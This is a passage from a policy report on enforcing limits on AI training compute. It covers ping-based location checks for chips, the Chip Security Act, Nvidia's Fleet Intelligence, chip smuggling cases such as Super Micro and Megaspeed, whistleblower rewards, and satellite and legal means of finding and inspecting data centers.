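| Topology-based geolocation | The networks a chip connects to suggest where it is | No |
| Ping-based geolocation | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Yes |

None of the methods that failed was secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate. Video, for example, is insecure because the holder controls the camera and can choose what the inspector sees.

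The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what the two methods that passed would cost and how many diverted chips each would find. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. Pings also scale better, because a landmark server can time many more chips at little extra cost, while an inspector has to make another trip for each new data center.

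CSET describes the overall cost as feasible but "non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier and more optimistic study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Conditional export controls on AI chips* values 1,700 H100-class chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each, so $1 million is the price of 40 chips. Even fifty times the IAPS estimate would be less than 7% of the $725 million price of the chips in a 29,000-chip cluster.

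CSET recommends using pings for routine checks and physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results. Companies could choose their own method at first, and BIS could later require whichever worked best or leave the choice open. One organization should know where every chip is meant to be, even after several changes of owner. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, and its list would in effect be a registry. CSET proposes that an independent operator certified by BIS run the servers, so that nobody with a stake in the result controls the test.

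In the study, CSET supports location checks because it expects them to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it warns that they have significant shortcomings, which have received too little attention and reduce their net value. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. He thinks the realistic goal is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings, because no system will stop every shipment.

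### The Chip Security Act

US law does not yet require location checks for AI chips in general. BIS came close in January 2025, when it created a special authorization for data center operators abroad who could verify that chips had stayed in the intended country. According to *Conditional export controls on AI chips*, the terms explicitly allowed operators to verify this with timed pings. The authorization was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since rescinded.

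The main proposal now is the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill covers high-performance chips in export control categories 3A090 and 4A090. Exporters would have to equip these chips with a "chip security mechanism" and report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use.

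The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Under the provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Secretary would have up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism on every covered chip "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

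A mechanism can be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure. Pings and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination would both qualify, and Commerce would decide which to require. It could follow CSET's advice and let companies choose at first. It could also require only audits, in which case the law would produce no technical location checks.

Rehman objects that regularly scheduled audits give holders time to move incriminating hardware, and argues for random or short-notice visits. Even a surprise visit can fail if the inspector only counts machines. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* notes that smugglers can pass an audit with non-functional replica servers and keep the real chips elsewhere. A good remedy would be having each chip sign a cryptographic challenge in front of the inspector, which a replica can't do.

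As of early December 2026, the bill is still a proposal. Its supporters want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress reliably passes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on a move to add three export control measures to the defense bill. The Chip Security Act was still under negotiation in mid-November. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that on December 3 Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a slate of chip bills for the first time. His support matters because his committee handles export controls. If the act passed this month in the committee's version, Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

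### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives responded in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

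Foster's account is one side of a private conversation, and he wants the bill to pass. He says Nvidia never put anything in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also reports that the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

But Nvidia's own software supports his position. In December 2025, three months before the association's statement, Nvidia was testing software that infers a chip's country or region from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025). The software was to work first on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, and Nvidia was also looking at supporting older chips.

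Both statements could be true, depending on what "feasible" means. Timing a reply from a cooperative customer's chip is clearly possible, but getting a reliable reply from a chip that a smuggler controls is much harder. Newsroom America notes that Nvidia would not say whether its software could prevent smuggling. The association also speaks for chipmakers that may be less prepared than Nvidia. But the committee's text calls only for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law is enacted, which already addresses much of the objection.

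### Nvidia makes its tool compulsory

The software, called Fleet Intelligence, began as an opt-in service that also monitored power use and temperature, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

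In *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Stanciuc (2026) describes Nvidia's announcement as a shift from its earlier opposition to tighter controls. The company made the announcement the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress about chips reaching China.

The requirement is a company policy, so Nvidia can change it without asking anyone. While it lasts, Nvidia has strong leverage to enforce it, because a neocloud that refuses could lose its supply of new chips. Customers seem willing to comply in exchange for chips. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips. He also worried that it would add another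 layer of compliance for honest customers who had already passed background checks.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center chips, enough for about three clusters of the size needed for a 10^26 FLOP run. The new requirement will raise that number, but it doesn't apply to American cloud companies or to businesses that buy chips for their own use. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it will be checking its own customers and could lose some of them if the checks are strict. CSET's proposal for an independent operator would address this conflict.

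### Security and privacy

Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. A backdoor would give outsiders hidden access, and a kill switch would let someone disable the chip remotely. In *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage*, Hoefer similarly warns that tracking could create new vulnerabilities and impose major costs on trusted American firms while doing little to stop Chinese developers. He prefers better customer vetting, closer oversight of resellers and more monitoring of cloud infrastructure.

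The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids such features. The passage it quotes is a little weaker. It says the act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a set area). So Commerce could not demand a kill switch under the act, but the passage does not stop a manufacturer from adding one.

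Privacy is a weaker objection to the ping itself. The ping reveals the chip's identity and its maximum distance from the server, which in the Singapore example places the chip within a circle 3,000 km across, but not the data the chip is processing. Fleet Intelligence collects more, and customers might reasonably worry that a record of power use would reveal when they were training a model. Congress could meet that concern by requiring only the signed reply and leaving the rest optional.

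The security objection is stronger, because any software that answers outside messages gives attackers a target. Nvidia has published Fleet Intelligence as open source, so outsiders can look for flaws and hidden functions. For data centers that stay disconnected from the internet for security, the Center for AI Safety points to the bill's option of on-site audits.

### Chips the checks would miss

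A new requirement would come too late for large numbers of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025. A software update could add location checks to some older chips, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. The bill would mainly help with chips exported from late 2027 onward.

A smuggler can also keep a newer chip offline. Training needs fast connections among the chips in a cluster, but it doesn't need the internet once the training data is on site. A chip that never responds proves nothing by itself, because it may be broken, in storage or in a secure facility. In a cluster of 3,000 chips, officials might expect a few dozen not to respond at any time, but if all 3,000 stopped responding a week after delivery, BIS would have good reason to send an inspector.

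By then the chips might be in Shenzhen, where BIS can't seize them. BIS could still cut off the buyer and investigate the middlemen, but it would need staff to follow up the leads. The check would do more to prevent the next shipment than to stop a training run on chips from the first.

Stolen keys are a more technical weakness. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key. Another device in the approved country could then use the key to impersonate the chip, and officials would see a normal result. Extraction takes skill and equipment, and would be expensive if each chip had its own key and needed separate work. The paper proposes identifying chips by physical features of the hardware, which act like a fingerprint. Its prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests,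 but has not been demonstrated at the scale of a data center. Officials would also need a trusted fingerprint of each chip taken before its sale, which they don't have for chips already in use.

Chips made outside US control, such as Huawei's, are out of scope because no American export law applies to them. Location checks also add little for chips that the United States has allowed China to buy, since they would only confirm that the chips were in China.

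The bill doesn't cover chips inside the United States either, because its duties apply only to exports and to transfers in foreign countries. A developer in California with 29,000 H100s would have nothing to report. BISI points out that Chinese firms operating in the United States can buy the same chips there. Only a domestic registry would record such purchases, and neither the bill nor the CNAS proposal would create one.

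A foreign company renting 3,000 chips through intermediaries would also pass, because the chips are where they should be. The check matters only if the company has the chips smuggled to its own site. Smuggling them is easy while no law requires location checks. It would become moderately difficult if BIS required regular pings and inspected clusters that didn't respond, since a missing shipment of that size would probably be noticed within weeks.

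Evasion would stay easy for a national government, which can train offline on chips it already has, keep inspectors out, and have a state laboratory try to extract keys. Pings could still help limit its supply of new American chips if BIS acts on the leads.

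## What chip smuggling cases show about evasion and discovery

No government appears to have halted a training run for breaking an AI law, so nobody can directly measure how often enforcement would succeed. The closest evidence comes from export controls. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers with a lot of money at stake have been evading the controls.

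Chip smuggling is an imperfect comparison for unauthorized training because smugglers have to move chips across borders, which creates shipping records, customs declarations, statements about the final user and international payments. A developer in California that trains on its own 29,000 H100s creates none of these. Smuggling is also easier to prove, because a restricted chip found in Shenzhen without a license is evidence of a violation whatever it was used for. Enforcers would know where a domestic developer is located, but if they often miss smuggled chips, they would probably do worse against that developer.

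### How many chips get through

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from repeated simulations of two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and re-export them. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large lots directly from chip or server makers, and send part of each lot to China. The simulations use known cases, where possible, to set the number of fronts and the size of orders, so the estimate depends on how typical those cases are.

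CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers claimed a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

If CNAS's median estimate is right and the chips were H100-class, smugglers brought in enough in one year for nearly five clusters, each able to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a hundred days. Even the low estimate of 10,000 chips would be enough for three runs at the EU threshold. CNAS estimates that smuggled chips made up 1 to 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. Epoch AI's later median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents covers a longer period, through 2025, and measures performance instead of the number of chips, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with CNAS's chip count.

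C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only the chips it could find in documents. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

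These total $15.1 million. At $25,000 each, the 140,000 chips in the CNAS median would cost $3.5 billion, more than 200 times as much. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the trade, since many records don't name the chips inside a server or a larger contract. The CNAS median could also be too high, which would explain part of the gap.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China without licenses. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the California server maker Super Micro; a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. According to BISI, the servers allegedly went through Taiwan and intermediaries in Southeast Asia,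 and the smugglers falsified documents.

Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to smuggle goods and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

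CNAS cites one smuggler's order for servers containing 2,400 H100s at $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips, well over the 29,000 needed for a 10^26 FLOP run in a hundred days.

The indictment describes a December 2025 inspection in which a Commerce Department officer came to see servers that were supposedly in storage. The real servers had already gone to China, and Sun allegedly helped set up dummy servers in their place and lied to the officer. Prosecutors brought charges three months later, so the dummies did not hide the scheme for long. But the scheme had begun around October 2023, about 29 months before the charges. In that time, a developer with those chips could have completed eight training runs of 100 days each.

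### A $170 million order

Later in March 2026, the authorities arrested one Hong Kong citizen and two US citizens after an FBI investigation. BISI reports that they allegedly ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million and signed false statements that the equipment was not going to China. At the usual eight chips per server, the order would have included 6,000 chips, about twice as many as a training run at the EU threshold needs.

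The alleged method required little more than a signature on a false certificate, which the seller may have no easy way to check. But the certificate also gives prosecutors a name, a date and a specific lie, which is easier to prove in court than a suspicion about where servers ended up. Prosecutors would have similar evidence against a domestic developer that signed a false statement about its training runs, but New York and Illinois don't require such a statement in their filings.

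### Megaspeed

Investigators want to know whether Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, also sent chips to China, which would have required a US license. C4ADS puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025 and describes a network of owners who may have ties to China. At $50,000 per chip, $4.6 billion would buy about 92,000 chips, and diverting a third of them would have provided enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run.

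The investigation began in 2024, after the Commerce Department's own monitoring detected suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive.

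The Justice Department then took the lead, and Commerce paused its inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). As of November 11, 2026, no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported, so the diversion remains an allegation.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed because of concerns from inspections of Megaspeed's data centers, where staff seemingly "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", but he did not believe the company had diverted chips.

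Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, wrote that he doesn't believe Nvidia ever sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them to China or planned to do so. This assurance covers only what Nvidia thought its buyers were doing, but US export law can also hold a supplier liable for ignoring warning signs. He also wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and listed new safeguards, including a chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls.

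CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that Huang did not recall anyone in the federal government questioning him about smuggling and knew of no law enforcement request to preserve or hand over records. According to the joint statement, Commerce investigators did ask Nvidia for records. Both accounts can be true if the request went to Nvidia's lawyers and Huang never heard of it. But if his memory is right, investigators had not interviewed him 18 months after they visited Nvidia's customer.

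Accounts differ on why the case has taken so long. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, unnamed insiders claim that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies obstructed chip investigations, and that some investigators turned to the FBI instead. The joint statement, however, credits the Megaspeed investigation to the "excellent work" of Lutnick's department. The Senate committee has authorized a subpoena in case Lutnick does not appear at a hearing on December 17.

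According to the joint statement, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip smuggling investigations under the current administration. The two cases from March 2026 are together worth about $2.7 billion. Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents would cost $33 billion at $50,000 each, so those two cases would make up about 8 percent of the trade. The true share may be higher because newer chips cost less for the same performance, but most smuggled chips have probably not led to charges.

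### What uncovers a violation

Customs officers are badly placed to find smuggled chips. Sellers told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS. The first leg, from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia, may also be legal. The violation often happens when the chips leave Malaysia, and the United States depends on the local government to police exports from there to China. BIS made 705 detentions and 232 seizures in the 2025 fiscal year, but these figures cover all kinds of controlled goods.

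Inspections work better when they examine a customer's behavior as well as its inventory. The warning sign at Megaspeed was that the company seemed unwilling to open some boxes, which an inspector who only counted the boxes would have missed.

Journalists have produced much of the public evidence of chip smuggling. CNAS drew on six news outlets that had independently reported large-scale smuggling, including two orders worth more than $100 million each. Some Chinese sellers spoke freely to reporters, presumably because they are out of US prosecutors' reach.

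Reporters have also found a route that begins inside the United States, where Chinese-owned firms can legally buy restricted chips. A CBS News investigation found that some of these firms then leased or sold chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Reporters can't demand bank records or seize servers, but they can push officials to act or at least explain themselves. The two departments issued their statement on Megaspeed after a week of heavy public attention.

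Payments are harder to disguise than cargo. Someone has to pay $170 million for 750 servers, and a new trading company rarely has that much money of its own. Investigators can trace the payment from the seller's account to the buyer's, and then to whoever funded the buyer. BISI describes a case in which a Florida company received a $4 million transfer to buy Nvidia chips and export them to Chinese firms. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, so investigators don't have to rely on what the exporter tells them.

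Investigators can lose track of payments at a bank in a country that won't share its records. A payment for servers also looks the same whether or not the buyer plans to divert them, so bank records are probably more useful for identifying the people behind a suspicious company than for finding the company. They would reveal little about a domestic developer, whose payments for chips and electricity are legal and expected.

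### How much BIS can check

BIS follows up on exports through end-use checks, in which an officer checks whether a foreign buyer is genuine and is using the goods as promised. BIS can do this before it grants a license or after the goods arrive. It rates the result favorable, unfavorable or "unverified". An unverified rating can mean that the buyer refused entry or that the officer could not find the goods.

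In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment. Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 percent. BIS had only 11 of these officers as of 2025, according to findings in a proposed amendment from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). If that number held for the whole year, each officer averaged nearly 150 checks, or about three a week, often in several countries.

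In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. The two counts may be based on different definitions. Kessler said enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and asked to increase enforcement positions from 299 to 669. The same staff handle every controlled product, and convictions from their cases in the 2025 fiscal year included those of people who had sent firearms to Mexico and aircraft parts to Venezuela.

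More visits would not be enough if BIS failed to act on the results. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed 642 post-shipment checks on exports to China and Hong Kong from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. It found that 99 were still open in the bureau's tracking system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, BIS had not added a buyer with an unsatisfactory result to its watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because their software can't alert them to an overdue check. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations.

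In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check, about 1 in 10,000. Most of those exports were presumably ordinary goods, so the ratio makes coverage look worse than it is. But checks in China do little against smugglers whose paperwork names a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore.

BIS could cover large chip deliveries in those countries with a fairly small share of its visits. If smugglers moved 140,000 chips a year in lots of 3,000, they would make fewer than 50 deliveries, though these would be mixed in with legitimate ones. The same chips would be much harder to find in lots of 50.

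### Paying insiders to report

A warehouse worker may know that the servers on the shelves are dummies, and an accountant may know who really paid for them. Insiders like these can save investigators months of work but risk their jobs by talking. Rewards and legal protection are meant to encourage them to come forward despite that risk.

The usual model for rewarding whistleblowers is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. It pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. CNAS reports that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies total penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion. These figures don't show how many of the violations the SEC would have found without whistleblowers.

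The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would offer the same percentages for tips about export violations. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a tip was credible and, if so, to open an investigation. Foreigners could submit tips, and informants could report anonymously, though BIS could require their names before paying them. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

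The bill is not yet law. It passed the Senate unanimously (Office of Senator Mike Rounds, *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*). A House version cleared committee in April 2026 (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025), but the full House does not seem to have voted. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill will lapse unless it passes by January 3, 2027.

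The potential rewards are large. BIS reached a $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials in 2026, and an award of 10 to 30 percent of that would be $25 million to $76 million. But the award is a share of the fine the government collects. A shell company in Malaysia may have no assets by the time BIS fines it, so an employee who exposed a shipment of 3,000 chips could receive nothing. Congress could solve this by setting a fixed minimum payment for tips that lead to a seizure.

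Another weakness is that the bill could delay reports until after a training run has finished. Compliance staff and internal auditors are among the people most likely to notice a violation, but the bill generally bars them from awards. One exception applies if they report the problem inside the company and then wait 120 days, which is longer than a 100-day training run. They could go to BIS immediately, but they might lose the award unless another exception applied, such as a reasonable belief that the company was obstructing an investigation.

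CNAS also recommends letting private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. Such lawsuits would be most useful when an agency is reluctant to pursue a case, as insiders quoted by CBS News say the Commerce Department was.

None of these rewards would cover reports about a California developer that trains on legally purchased chips, because such a developer breaks no export rule. SB 53 offers no reward, but it forbids retaliation against employees who report violations of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The act's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who runs the cluster would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law,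 which protects employees who report violations of the law to the government.

Insiders are still the best source of evidence against such a company. It can keep inspectors out and its records private, but it can't run 29,000 chips without engineers, technicians and finance staff, any of whom could leave for a competitor and talk. The more people who know about a violation, the harder it is to conceal. The company can lower the risk of discovery by telling most of its staff that the run is lawful, so a rule is easier to enforce when ordinary staff can recognize a violation. For example, a technician can tell how many chips a cluster has, but probably not whether a safety framework is adequate.

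A national government can imprison its employees for talking and can threaten their families, and no American court can give them their jobs back. It is also unlikely to pay a US fine, so there would be no money for a reward. Insiders are more useful against the private suppliers such a government relies on. A state laboratory that needs smuggled chips has to buy them through brokers and freight companies, whose employees may live in Taiwan, Singapore or California and could safely accept a reward.

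## Finding and inspecting data centers

A smuggled chip can be anywhere, but a frontier training run normally needs its chips close together, in a building with a large supply of power and cooling. Enforcers can look for such a building from outside without asking anyone. To learn what the chips are computing, they have to enter the site or make the developer hand over records and access, and both require legal authority.

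### What a data center shows from outside

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which has to leave the building. A rack of recent Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a non-AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The cooling equipment for such racks usually has to stand outdoors, where satellites can see it. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish AI data centers from warehouses and factories.

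The cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of the site's power. Epoch AI counts the units and fans in a satellite image, estimates from the specifications of similar products how much heat each unit can remove, and then calculates:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / power per chip

IT power is the electricity that reaches the computers. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from lighting and power equipment. The power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the server and network.

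Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of data centers' IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site estimated at 40 megawatts, the size needed for a 10^26 FLOP run in a hundred days, could therefore have anywhere from 29 to 56 megawatts. A 29-megawatt site could do 7×10^25 FLOP in that time and a 56-megawatt site 1.4×10^26, so the estimate is too imprecise to establish whether a run would exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

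The type of chip also affects how much computing capacity a site gets from each megawatt. By Epoch AI's figures, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of 818,000 H100s. Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power, 946 megawatts, but the capacity of 1.1 million H100s, or about 50 percent more per megawatt.

American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the number and capacity of the generators and sometimes includes blueprints. Heat can show whether a finished site is running. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run continuously. A thermal imaging satellite launched in March 2026 can distinguish details as small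 as 3.5 meters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database has 96 sites, mostly in the United States. Many of the missing sites are probably not hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and relies mostly on public sources. A government with its own satellites and access to utility records should be able to find more.

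Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data center with a tip. It learned from a news report that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, searched satellite images of the county for cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. A developer that wanted to hide a site would not announce it, but the construction could still reveal it. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025 and a construction time of around two years, so enforcers might learn of a site that size long before its first training run. They can't count on that much warning, because xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days.

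### How small a site must be to escape notice

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Large cooling towers are only economical above 5 to 10 megawatts, and smaller sites use cooling equipment that is common on other buildings. The table combines the paper's descriptions with the earlier figure of 1.4 kilowatts per H100.

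| Site power | H100s | Compute in 100 days (FLOP) | Cooling visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 MW | 29,000 | 10^26 | Cooling towers or many large chillers |
| 10 MW | 7,100 | 2.5×10^25 | Cooling towers or a chiller plant, unusual on so small a building |
| 1 MW | 710 | 2.5×10^24 | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 0.1 MW | 71 | 2.5×10^23 | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container |

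A 4-megawatt site can support a training run at the EU threshold and is well below the 10-megawatt line. A run at the American threshold is harder to keep below that line, because it would take more than 13 months at a 10-megawatt site. Scher and colleagues propose a ban at 10^24 FLOP, which would require enforcers to find 0.4-megawatt sites that have no distinctive appearance.

The 10-megawatt figure is based on one study, in which an image classifier recognized every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but searching a whole country is harder than classifying a given set of images. The Federation of American Scientists limits its own guidance to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts.

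Electricity records are of limited use for finding data centers. A data center draws a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has at least 137 such mines. A data center that generates its own power may not appear in a utility's records.

### A building is not a training run

Evidence gathered from outside a data center works best when the violation is visible from outside. In 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Memphis site showed 35 gas turbines, but the company had permits for only 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from that October showed 12. Anyone could check compliance without entering the site by counting the turbines and comparing the number with the permit.

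A training run has no distinctive outward sign. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can even tell AI data centers from other kinds. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image with a similar limitation, since heat shows that the machines are running but not what they are computing.

Even when an AI site and its owner are known, it may be unclear who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives the site's power as 237 megawatts and its capacity as 199,000 H100-equivalents, but lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Enforcers will therefore often have to ask who is using a site, and they need legal powers to do so effectively.

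### Access powers in Europe and South Korea

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets its AI Office evaluate the model through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) or other technical means, "including source code".

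The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, lets the Commission request a model's weights, the servers that host it and all the access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. These are strong powers over a finished model, but neither article provides for entering a building, and neither would be likely to cover a half-trained model on a cluster that isn't yet hosting it for anyone.

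Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, allow the EU's AI Office to carry out on-site inspections, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The new powers apply to the office's supervision of certain AI systems, meaning products built on models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that these include systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms. An inspector could therefore visit a company to investigate its chatbot, but the amendments do not appear to allow a visit just because the company is training a new model.

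The EU AI Office also has few people to send on inspections. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, comes closer to giving the government power to inspect developers. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP must assess and reduce the models' risks and report the results to the science ministry. If the ministry suspects a violation or receives a complaint, it can demand materials and send officials into the company's workplaces to examine its books and documents.

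The act is less clear about data centers where the developer only rents the chips. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. The power is in force but has therefore had little practical effect so far.

### What US regulators can do

No US federal law specifically lets officials enter a data center to check a training run. BIS can demand records, but only about exports. The Environmental Protection Agency can enter a site to inspect its generators under the Clean Air Act, and a fire inspector can enter the server rooms, but neither has authority to ask what the chips are computing.

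When its temporary provisions are in force, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president inspect companies' premises and records for purposes connected with national defense. President Biden relied on the act to require reports on AI training in Executive Order 14110. No president appears to have used it to enter a data center, and a company would probably argue in court that checking compliance with an AI law is not a defense purpose.

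State officials rely mainly on documents. California's attorney general can subpoena records and sue a developer, but the state's SB 53 creates no inspectors. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are closer to inspections, but private auditors hired by the developer will conduct them.

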